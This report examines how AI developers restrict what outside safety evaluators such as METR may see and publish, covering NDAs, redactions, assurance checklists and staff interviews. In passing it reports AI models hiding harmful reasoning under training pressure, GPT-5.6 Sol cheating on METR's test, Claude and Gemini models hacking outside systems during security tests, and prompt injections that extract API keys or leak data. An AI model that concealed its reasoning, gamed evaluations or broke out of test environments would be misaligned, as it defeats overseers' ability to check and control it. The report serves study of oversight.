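# How AI companies limit what outside evaluators can examine and publish

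## What outside evaluators do and what they depend on

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, sometimes let outside organisations examine those systems for dangers. These organisations, called third-party evaluators, test a company's models or judge its evidence about risk, and they usually publish a report. Most of their work requires models, documents and staff time that only the company can provide, and they usually sign contracts that limit what they may reveal. The company therefore influences both what the evaluators learn and what the public reads.

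On 5 November 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a report based on eleven weeks of work with internal data and staff interviews at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove or blur non-public information before publication, and that it took out most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that METR's work had become harder to check. "We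 redacted a lot," he wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), citing commercial sensitivity and the danger of giving others a roadmap.

METR could still publish some numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But that estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI) that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once and its pace was otherwise unchanged. The internal models rule out that reading. METR also wrote that it had seen no significant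 bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, though it was not confident of this. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check that conclusion.

The exercise still gave the public information that Anthropic's own publications had not. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

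### The evaluators, and how little they once saw

METR studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether their developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that their developers did not intend. Redwood Research works on keeping AI systems under control even if they act against their developers, and reviews companies' safety evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

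METR depends on AI companies more for information it cannot get elsewhere than for money. It runs on donations and takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them. Of the fifteen model evaluation reports that METR lists, twelve came out of partnerships with the developer. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download and run.

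A commenter on the forum LessWrong compared evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that stayed quiet about Enron's books because Enron was too big a client to lose. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who wrote the post under discussion, found the tension concerning but said Redwood mostly avoids it because it could survive losing its official relationships with developers. An evaluator whose main work requires access to unreleased models is more exposed to this pressure, regardless of who funds it.

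In the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and an early Claude before release. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further to bring out hidden abilities), and it never received the final version that OpenAI deployed. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the evaluator to reveal specified information without the company's consent. It had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect the decision to release. METR later said that the work should not be called an audit of either model. It regarded the exercises as informal pilots that lacked the access a proper evaluation needs.

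Access then shrank for a while. In 2024, AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracked the companies' safety practices, surveyed the field and found only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an evaluator before release. In that case, Google DeepMind had given outside groups, apparently including UK AISI, access to two Gemini models, but had left the safety training in place and not allowed fine-tuning. The survey listed "Currently nothing" for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to METR's *Updates*, by late 2026 Anthropic had given METR access to data on unreleased models, and OpenAI had let one METR employee and one Redwood employee spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring system. The OpenAI exercise comes close to the work of an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee.

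### Four kinds of assessment

**Testing a model** is the oldest of these jobs. The evaluator gives the model tasks, such as long programming projects, and records how well it does. An ordinary user account is poorly suited to this because safety filters and trained refusals can hide abilities that a determined user might still reach. AI Lab Watch argued that evaluators should therefore have somewhat deeper access than users, because if they can't draw out a dangerous ability even without the filters, that is better evidence that users will fail too. To test what someone could do with a stolen model, evaluators need even deeper access, since a thief would have the whole model.

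Even a well-equipped evaluator needs some facts that testing cannot provide. METR collects some of them with an assurance checklist, a list of factual statements about the model that it asks the company to confirm. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) prints the list for Anthropic. The list includes the statements that Anthropic had done no training aimed at silently reducing a relevant ability, and that METR was seeing the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts) rather than a summary. OpenAI answered a similar list for GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

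**Reviewing a company's own risk report** starts with an argument the company has already written. A risk assessment is a reasoned judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is, so it covers more than any single test. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. To criticise such a report, a reviewer needs the unredacted text, the underlying data and people who will answer questions.

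A reviewer can also accept a company's conclusion but reject its argument. METR (2026) did this in its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It based its confidence on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field since its release. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one.

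The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, divides the work differently. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists confirmation of a developer's work, robustness (tests using the outsider's own methods) and supplementation (lending expertise or capacity the developer lacks). The list is sensible, but the forum says the developer engages the assessors and sets the timing and depth of their work.

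**Assessing a whole company** makes sense because a developer can use a powerful model internally long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. METR piloted this kind of assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The evaluator has to know things that customers can't observe: how the company's own AI agents have misbehaved, whether its monitoring would catch an agent that did serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research.

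**Investigating an incident** means working backwards from something that went wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the planned fixes address the cause. They would need to run the models involved, reproduce what happened, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Anthropic signed an agreement along these lines with METR after its models turned out to have a live internet connection during security tests, though they had been told they were in a simulation. METR gets transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic says the agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. METR estimates that a full investigation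 would take weeks or months.

### Producing facts and judging them

These jobs mix fact generation and evidence analysis, which Buck Shlegeris thinks people conflate too often. Fact generation means producing new findings, such as that a model completes a certain task. Evidence analysis means working out what findings, mostly other people's, imply about risk. He counts capability tests by METR and UK AISI as fact generation and METR's review of the sabotage report as evidence analysis, while METR's assessment of the four companies involved both. He thinks that when the risks become serious, outsiders should generate only a small share of the relevant facts and companies should report the rest. He doubts that one organisation gains much from doing both kinds of work, since they require different skills.

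Under this division, any errors in the supplied facts carry over into the analyst's conclusions, and those facts can be hard to check from outside. In its 2025 review, METR received estimates comparing the effective computing power used to train two Claude models, but could not verify them directly. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to find out whether their accounts matched. By publication it had completed one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency but gave only limited evidence that the answers were accurate.

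Shlegeris also asks whether a report's conclusion relied on facts that the report does not state. He provisionally calls this "evidence-laundering" and says he means no insult by it. He counts capability tests as evidence-laundering by the evaluator, presumably because the evaluator keeps its test tasks private. METR's finding on bottlenecks in November 2026 also fits his definition, but it relied on the company's secrets rather than the evaluator's.

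### From agreement to publication

An assessment begins with an agreement that includes an NDA and sets the scope, meaning the questions, models, dates and systems the evaluator may examine. The agreement may also allow a silent exit, which lets a participant leave without the public learning that it took part. The evaluator then asks its questions. The company may require pre-justification, which means the evaluator must explain why it needs an answer before the company will consider giving one.

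Once the evaluator has access and begins its analysis, it also restricts information among its own staff. Under the policy in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model, and they discuss it by codename. This protects the company's secrets and METR's access to them, but it leaves fewer colleagues who could catch a mistake.

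The company reviews the evaluator's draft before publication. It may have only a right to see the text first, or it may have an approval right, the contractual power to stop or change a publication. Anthropic checked the 2025 sabotage review before publication under a mutual NDA. METR reports that Anthropic changed nothing, and that both sides informally understood the purpose to be preventing leaks rather than approving conclusions about risk. METR may publish a redaction summary statement on whether the company removed anything important to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that there was no such information beyond what the text explicitly notes.

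A company can thus limit what the evaluator sees, chiefly through scope, questions and access, or what the evaluator may say, through the NDA and the review of the draft. An evaluator that has not seen something may reach a wrong conclusion. For example, Anthropic at first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to keep incriminating reasoning out of view. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If METR had not asked, it would have relied on the first answer, and no reader could have noticed.

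Limiting what an evaluator may publish does not change whether its conclusion is sound, but it makes it harder for readers to judge. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, METR withdrew one objection after Anthropic privately explained why the model had become less prone to refuse safety research. Readers know that the objection was answered, but they cannot judge the answer or compare it with what they know from other sources. The stakes were low in this case because the objection was minor and METR wrote that redacted information had no large influence on its overall conclusions.

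Removing limits on what evaluators can examine does not remove limits on what they can publish, or vice versa. For the November 2026 report, METR had what it called "unprecedented access to internal data", but the public could not see most of the important evidence. METR can publish its findings on the DeepSeek models without anyone's permission, but it has no developer to answer a checklist.

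## Why companies withhold information, and which reasons hold

A good reason to keep a fact from the public may not justify keeping it from an evaluator who has signed an NDA. In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 but removed passages from the public version (METR, 2026). The reasons a company might give for withholding information fall roughly into trade secrets, security, legal exposure, privacy and reputation.

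### Trade secrets

Companies spend heavily to find out how best to train their models, which data to use and how much computing power to apply. A rival who learned the answers could avoid some of that expense. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) call this danger "capability reconstruction", in which someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model without copying the original. They wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

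A model's outputs can be valuable too, because a rival can train its own model on them, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. The raw chain of thought is presumably more useful for distillation than the finished answer. That would explain why METR treats hidden chains of thought as sensitive. It may also explain why METR cut some longer reasoning extracts from its GPT-5 report, a redaction that Sato, a METR employee, mentioned on LessWrong.

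These are good reasons not to publish a training recipe. They are weaker reasons to withhold it from an evaluator under an NDA, although METR works with several competing developers and its staff could carelessly reveal one developer's secret to another. A company can reduce that risk by giving the evaluator a relative figure or a yes-or-no answer instead of the method. Whether training had put pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought mattered a good deal to METR's 2025 review, and Anthropic could answer that question, even publicly, without explaining how it trains models. Trade secrecy therefore seldom justifies withholding a fact about the resulting model that bears on its safety.

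### Security

If a company's monitoring system checks only some of its AI agents' actions, the company shouldn't publish the rule for selecting them, because anyone who knew it could avoid the checks. But an evaluator needs to know the rule to judge whether the monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour. The Frontier Model Forum also applies the security argument to evaluators. It wants the documents they receive to balance completeness with security, particularly for safeguards, because details could help someone defeat them.

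Many security reasons for withholding information are temporary. Publishing a flaw in a model's safety filters is dangerous before the flaw is fixed and much less so afterwards. Security researchers therefore often report a flaw privately and publish it later, and Hurel and colleagues want AI evaluators and developers to formalise the same practice. A company that withholds a fact for this kind of reason should be able to say when the reason will no longer apply.

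Companies have a lasting reason to withhold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them has the model for good. Evaluators can usually run the model, or even fine-tune it, on machines the company controls, so the risk of theft justifies refusing to give them a copy but not refusing to allow the tests.

### Legal exposure and privacy

A company's lawyers may not want an evaluator to hold a copy of the record of an internal incident, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, because a court could order the evaluator to produce it as evidence in a lawsuit. They have a stronger argument for withholding their own advice. Under US law, attorney-client privilege protects communications between a company and its lawyers, and the company can lose that protection by showing them to outsiders. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so the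 company can reasonably withhold its lawyers' opinion of the incident from the evaluator, but not what the agent did. Fear of a lawsuit is also a poor reason to keep the incident from the public, because the people who might sue include those it harmed.

Disclosure duties mostly affect timing. News of a release date or a jump in capability can move share prices, so a company may need to tell all investors at once. An evaluator can be told earlier if it keeps the information confidential and does not trade on it. METR even warns its staff against forecasting on public prediction markets about subjects on which they may have inside knowledge. Contracts with third parties are harder to work around. A company that has promised a data supplier confidentiality can't break that promise, but it can ask the supplier for an exception and write one into the next contract.

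Privacy is a reason to withhold information about people who never agreed to take part in an assessment. Transcripts of conversations with users may contain medical or financial details, and a staff survey may reveal who criticised a manager. Evaluators rarely need names to judge risk, so the company can usually remove them before sharing the material, and the evaluator can publish totals. When evaluators interview staff, they may instead need to keep names from the company.

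### Reputation

A company that skipped a planned safety test may want to hide this because customers and recruits would think less of it. That harm comes from people learning something true and relevant, so it doesn't justify withholding the fact from the evaluator or the public. The company's best argument is that participation is mostly voluntary, and a company that suffers for being candid may stop inviting evaluators. This justifies giving the company time to respond and space to explain, but not letting it delete the finding.

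Some requests are hard to classify. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for assessing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. METR had recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. METR described OpenAI's response partly by comparing the published paper with an earlier draft, but removed that comparison at OpenAI's request because OpenAI considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential. METR's conclusions did not change. Confidentiality may encourage companies to share rough drafts early, when advice is most useful. But the comparison was evidence of what OpenAI had changed after outside advice, and METR's description does not suggest that it contained a trade secret or would have helped an attacker.

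### How a harmless statement can leak

METR's list of easy mistakes includes confirming that it does not have access to something, which "reveals information by exclusion". Suppose a journalist asks an evaluator every month whether it is testing an unreleased model from a certain company. If staff truthfully say no when it isn't and decline to comment when it is, the journalist can tell that the answer is yes as soon as they decline. Likewise, if only three companies could have supplied a model, denying that two of them did so identifies the third. Staff can avoid this by giving the same reply whatever the truth is, so METR provides standard responses to sensitive questions.

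General comparisons can leak information in the same way. METR's staff are allowed to say that a company's published safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, because anyone can check the policy. Outside official communications, they should not say that no company has a model close to being able to do some task. A listener who hears this from someone who has seen unreleased models learns something about those models.

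But almost every fact narrows the possibilities a little, so a company could use this argument to withhold nearly anything. To make it convincing, the company should be able to explain what a rival already knows, what the extra fact would add, and what the rival could then do. The practice also harms the public, because a METR researcher who has seen something alarming in an unreleased model has to give a journalist the same non-answer as a researcher who has seen nothing.

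### The evaluator's own security

A company that shares secrets with an evaluator also depends on the evaluator's ability to keep them. METR sorts information about models, its relationships with companies, its policy work and its funding into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. Staff mark Slack channels and documents with the level so nobody has to remember it. METR also silos sensitive projects. Researchers evaluating a non-public model work on a secret copy of METR's code that only they can open, and nobody else can see the model's output. METR uses animal codenames such as "playful-panda", and staff call the developer the "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. New staff have one-to-one training in which a colleague asks them sensitive questions and they practise answering. METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

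An outside auditor, Insight Assurance, examined part of this system and concluded in METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* that METR had suitably designed its security controls as of 1 August 2025. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a given date, not whether they work over time. The audit included the platform METR uses to run its evaluations but excluded developers' sandboxes and non-production accounts.

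On 31 August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. The first began in March on a researcher's personal cloud server, outside the audited platform, where the researcher was running AI agents through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker prompted one of the agents to reveal its API key (the credential a program uses to reach a model) and installed another key to keep access to the server. Over three weeks, the attacker used model credits worth about $600,000. That figure was the credits' commercial value and not a direct loss, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out, because the developer had given them to METR for free. With free credits, METR also had no natural spending limit to alert it, and its staff were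 used to heavy usage and strange error messages from testing unreleased models.

In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to gain access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their credentials. Around the same time, METR had accidentally made one of its databases open to queries through its public transcript viewer. Because of a bug, outsiders could reach unpublished evaluation data, including some output from sensitive models that METR had stored there by mistake. The hackers had probed this entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. METR took the entry point offline when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported it.

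METR investigated with its security consultants and believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident. It says they obtained no output from private models, no hidden chains of thought, and no company secrets about training, release dates or internal incidents. The stolen key gave access only to public models. In May, however, anyone who found the bug could have reached some sensitive output. METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems, hired a security lead and added spending alerts where possible. It showed its account to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes in response to their comments.

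### The threats that access creates

Hurel and colleagues drew up a wider list of threats from three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts. Google supported the project. The list has seven categories, plus weaponisation as a possible outcome.

| Threat | What happens | Example in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy, by stealing the weights or by distillation | OpenAI's suspicions about DeepSeek |
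| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model | US charges against a former Google employee over data-centre secrets |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for instance by poisoning its data | WormGPT, a criminal chatbot built on an open model |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets around the safeguards without altering the model | Hidden instructions in an email that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data |
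| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals sensitive material by mistake | The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model |
| Credential compromise | An attacker obtains an outsider's login details | The theft of access tokens from a Salesloft chatbot |
| Access persistence | Access continues after the agreed period and an attacker exploits it | An open folder left by an Anthropic contractor, with no evidence of misuse |
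| Weaponisation (outcome) | Someone uses the model to cause harm | A criminal's use of Claude to develop ransomware |

Hurel and colleagues say that some of these threats are hypothetical and that their examples do not necessarily come from third-party evaluations. The LLaMA case is the closest to a leak from such an evaluation. Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers, and all of it, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, and querying a model or seeing evaluation results as the least risky overall, though they present these ratings as indicative.

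In METR's March incident, credentials were compromised and an attacker tried to keep access. The May bug caused an accidental exposure. Both are ordinary computer security problems, though two incidents at one organisation can't show how common such problems are. Expiring credentials, stronger logins and deleting data when the work ends are fairly ordinary remedies, and none of them requires a company to narrow the questions an evaluator may ask.

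The study mostly leaves out the danger that the model itself misbehaves during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet from or through a third party's test environment and broke into the systems of three organisations. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) relays a report that Google's Gemini also hacked three companies during a test run by the security firm Irregular, and that Irregular was involved in similar incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. METR found no such case in an initial scan of its own evaluations. These incidents give companies good reason to inspect an evaluator's test environment before a dangerous model runs in it, but not to withhold documents.

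The Frontier Model Forum asks evaluators to show they can handle privileged access before they receive it, which is a fair condition after METR's near-misses. It also wants companies to provide "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and weights. Hurel and colleagues likewise advise evaluators to request only what their work needs, but say developers must make sure the access is adequate. It is hard to decide who should set the minimum. The forum writes that a full review of a company's safety argument needs comprehensive documentation, including the evidence from testing and the criteria for decisions. An evaluator often can't tell which of those documents matter until it has read them.

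### Telling a protective reason from a self-serving one

METR judges redactions by weighing how much disclosure would harm the company against how much it would help the public understand risk. METR (2026) applied this test to five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report and found that disclosure would harm Anthropic to some degree in every case without significantly improving public understanding of risk. In its review of the March version, METR (2026) expressed a reservation about some of the information in one redaction. Anthropic had labelled four of the five redactions as intellectual property, but METR found that one of those four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive.

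This comparison can show that a redaction does little damage, but not why the company wanted it. In a fuller test, the company would have to name who could use the fact to do harm and how, and withhold only what is needed to prevent that harm. It would also have to withhold the same kind of fact when the news is good. If a company publishes its monitoring system's success rate after a good quarter, it can't credibly call the figure a security secret after a bad one. OpenAI's rule about drafts may pass this last check, since it covers flattering and unflattering drafts alike, but it does poorly on the first because it doesn't specify any harm that the comparison in METR's review would have caused.

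The test works badly when a fact is both valuable to rivals and awkward for the company. Details of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research could give others a roadmap, as McCandlish said, and could also strengthen calls for regulation. A company would make the same redactions, and could give the same explanation, whether it was worried only about rivals or only about regulation.

It also needs someone who has seen the withheld fact. METR could judge the five redactions because it had the full text, but readers have to trust its judgment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's policy provides for an independent review of a "significantly redacted" risk report only if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar.

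Even when a company withholds information only to prevent harm, the public can lose the evidence it most needs. If an evaluator found a simple way for AI agents to evade a company's monitoring, publishing the method would help anyone who wanted to use it. But without the method, outside experts could not check how serious the weakness was or whether the company had fixed it.

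## How evaluators get questions answered

An NDA lets a company share secrets with an evaluator but doesn't require the company to answer any particular question. Someone at the company still has to understand the question, find a colleague who knows the answer and decide how much to share. METR described several of these exchanges in an appendix to its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report. One led Anthropic to correct its statement about training pressure on Claude Opus 4's chain of thought.

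### One question, from need to answer

The company had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so Anthropic's monitoring would probably catch the model planning something harmful. But companies train models partly by scoring their attempts at tasks and reinforcing what scores well. If the scoring penalizes harmful content in the chain of thought, the model may learn to stop writing such content down while still acting on it. METR therefore needed to know how Anthropic had treated the chain of thought in training, which it could not learn from testing the finished model.

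To meet this need, METR put statements on its assurance checklist and asked for a brief explanation with each answer. One statement was that the model had received no negative reward "directly on its CoT" for reasoning about scheming, deception and similar misbehaviour. The word "directly" makes the statement easier to answer, since almost any training affects a model's reasoning indirectly. It also makes the statement less precise, because a company could truthfully confirm it even if penalties aimed at the model's final answers had also changed its reasoning.

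At this point a company may require evaluators to justify a request before it responds. Public first-hand accounts of this step are hard to find, and METR describes none in its appendix, so the drawbacks largely have to be inferred. The closest example in the appendix is a test of Anthropic's monitors that METR considered running with MALT, its collection of transcripts in which AI agents behave in ways that could spoil an evaluation. METR dropped the idea after talking to Anthropic's researchers, having decided that those behaviours were too different from the ones Anthropic was monitoring for. The conversation saved both sides work. This is the best argument for asking evaluators to explain their requests, since company staff often know that a request won't produce what an outsider hopes.

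In that case, though, METR made the decision. If the company decides, the evaluator has to give a convincing reason before it has seen the evidence, so it can only ask about problems it already suspects. METR could easily have justified a question about the chain of thought, because researchers already knew that training could distort it. It would have been much harder to justify reading a month of messages between training staff in case something looked wrong, even though that might reveal a problem nobody had thought of. Explaining a question also takes time and tells the company what the evaluator suspects. Revealing a suspicion matters little if the company is candid, but it would help a company that wanted to prepare a flattering answer.

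Next, the question has to reach people who can answer it. The employee who deals with evaluators may know little about how a particular model was trained, and every colleague who passes the question on can simplify it. Anthropic reduced the number of intermediaries by letting a small METR team discuss the material with Anthropic staff in a joint Slack channel. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research about what Apollo saw when testing an early version of Opus 4. METR doesn't identify who answered the checklist.

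Lawyers may then want to clear the reply. METR discloses that some of its finished posts needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff, but that approval covered METR's text rather than OpenAI's answers to its questions. Accounts of lawyers clearing a company's answers before an evaluator sees them are as hard to find as accounts of pre-justification, though it probably happens sometimes, since companies worry about lawsuits. A cautious lawyer would probably change "there is none" to "we know of none". METR summarises one of OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model released in November 2025, as "no known evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results". That wording doesn't show a lawyer was involved, because careful engineers also write this way and the summary is METR's. But an evaluator can't tell from such a sentence whether anyone looked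 for the evidence.

An answer can also be narrower than the question. METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. According to METR, Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy related to sabotage risks or mitigations. That answer is reassuring, but it might not cover an employee who had complained that a test result in one of those documents was misleading. Anthropic may have said more than METR included in its short summary.

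After Anthropic called the training pressure negligible, METR asked for more detail on this and four other subjects: the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors, a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions of the model, the growth in effective computing power between models, and whistleblowing. Several answers improved when METR persisted. On computing power, Anthropic at first shared only a little about its method, but it later explained how it had estimated the contribution of better algorithms and said whether Opus 4's final score on a programming benchmark matched predictions from early in training.

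METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and received the last version of Anthropic's report more than two months later, on 26 October. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with many of the objections. Anthropic believed more discussion and time could have resolved some of the remaining disagreements, but it chose to publish rather than wait for consensus.

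### The miscommunication about training

Anthropic explained the correction in its published report, writing that training had probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning and could have made that reasoning less faithful in indirect ways. It blamed internal miscommunications that had become clear only through METR's questions, and said that working with METR had sped up some changes in its practices. It later explained in its documentation for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, how it had dealt with such training pressures in several of its models.

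The correction mattered to METR's analysis. One of the three significant issues in the final review was that Opus 4 might pursue a harmful goal without writing it down, especially if training had discouraged it from doing so. METR also thought Anthropic should take more seriously the possibility that the model had learned during training to cheat on tasks and hide it. METR still thought the risk was very low because it considered Opus 4 too limited to do serious damage.

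METR would probably have missed the problem if it had been limited to a fixed list of questions, even though its list covered the subject. The people who answered for Anthropic apparently believed what they wrote, and "negligible" looks like a complete answer. Someone could give that answer from a general impression of how the company trains its models, but saying how much pressure there was presumably requires looking at what the training process actually rewarded. The request for details prompted the new investigation, though METR doesn't describe what Anthropic examined.

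The checklist also had a catch-all item, which asked Anthropic to confirm that it had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging the most dangerous things the model could do on its own. This protects against a company knowingly withholding important information, but not against wrong answers from employees who don't know that their colleagues did something different.

Now that this mistake is public, evaluators can ask companies in future to name every stage of training in which a model's score depended on its chain of thought. METR could have asked for full training details at the start, but the list contained ten main statements, and METR had no way of knowing which answer would need correcting. Asking for records on all ten would have meant far more work for Anthropic, most of it probably wasted. Follow-up questions let an evaluator ask for more detail where an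 answer seems thin or where a great deal depends on it.

A strict requirement that METR justify its questions in advance could have prevented the discovery. Anthropic could have said it had already answered the question, and METR would have had to argue, without evidence, that the company might be mistaken about its own training. One case can't show how often companies make such mistakes. This is the only one of the five follow-ups in which METR reports that Anthropic corrected an earlier answer.

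### Four ways to get an answer

Evaluators use checklists, questionnaires, interviews and direct inspection, often in the same assessment.

| Method | What the evaluator can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance checklist | Whether the company will commit itself to a specific statement | That the people answering know the facts, have looked and are honest |
| Written questionnaire | Whether the company's explanations are consistent with each other and with other evidence | That the company has left out nothing important |
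| Staff interview | Whether an employee's account matches the company's | That the employee knows the subject and feels free to speak |
| Direct inspection | What the records contain, including things the company didn't mention | That the records are genuine and complete, and that the evaluator understands them |

METR introduced the assurance checklist in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. The exact wording isn't public because METR removed it from the published report, Sato explained. METR's later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows more clearly how such a list works. For each assumption behind its risk assessment, METR summarised what OpenAI had told it. For example, METR assumed that the model had no unexpectedly easy opportunities to sabotage safety or security work at OpenAI. OpenAI assured METR that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation functions, and did not let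 the model perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

METR writes that it did not independently verify these statements and assumed they were true. Its own tests supported a few of them. METR read the model's reasoning and found no sign that the model was underperforming on purpose, and the scores fitted the trend of earlier models. But no test of the model could have shown how OpenAI used it internally. One of the assurances, on how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning, refers to GPT-5 rather than the newer model. This may be a slip in METR's summary, which is easy to make when an evaluator reuses a list from one model to the next.

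A checklist can still discourage careless or dishonest answers if enough people read them. METR asked Anthropic to make its answers available to its employees, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. This conflicted somewhat with METR's plan to interview employees who had not seen the answers, because employees who have read the company's version may repeat it, knowingly or not. An evaluator who wants both checks should probably do the interviews first.

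Written questionnaires ask for explanations rather than confirmation, and can cover matters that are hard to put as a single statement, such as how a company's monitoring works. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes some of what METR learned from such questionnaires when it assessed four companies in early 2026. The companies described how they used AI agents internally and said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR also relied on information about the models' architecture to conclude that none of the companies' most capable models could reason at length without writing the reasoning down. It could partly check this by testing how well models did without a chain of thought, but the conclusion still depended on the companies' descriptions.

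When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI updated its answers to key claims from that questionnaire. Updating old answers is quicker than starting again and makes changes easier to spot, but both sides may miss a new question that the new model raises. METR needed OpenAI's help more than usual because METR's main test had become unreliable. The test estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR concluded, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

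A company can also survey its staff and give the evaluator the results. Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February 2026 report on automated research, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. Too few people had answered, and the questions were poorly framed and not detailed enough. METR also knew from its own research that people are poor at judging how much AI helps them, a problem that more responses would not fix. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed that the tools had made them faster.

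For the staff interviews in the 2025 review, Anthropic posted an open call on Slack for volunteers who knew the relevant subjects. Volunteers might be unusually happy with or critical of the company, so it helped that Anthropic also let METR contact other employees privately. One-to-one conversations make it easier for an employee to disagree with the official account, and the interviewer can follow up when an answer is vague. But an interview mainly reveals what someone believes. If METR had asked an employee who shared the misunderstanding about training pressure, the answer would have matched the checklist and seemed to confirm it.

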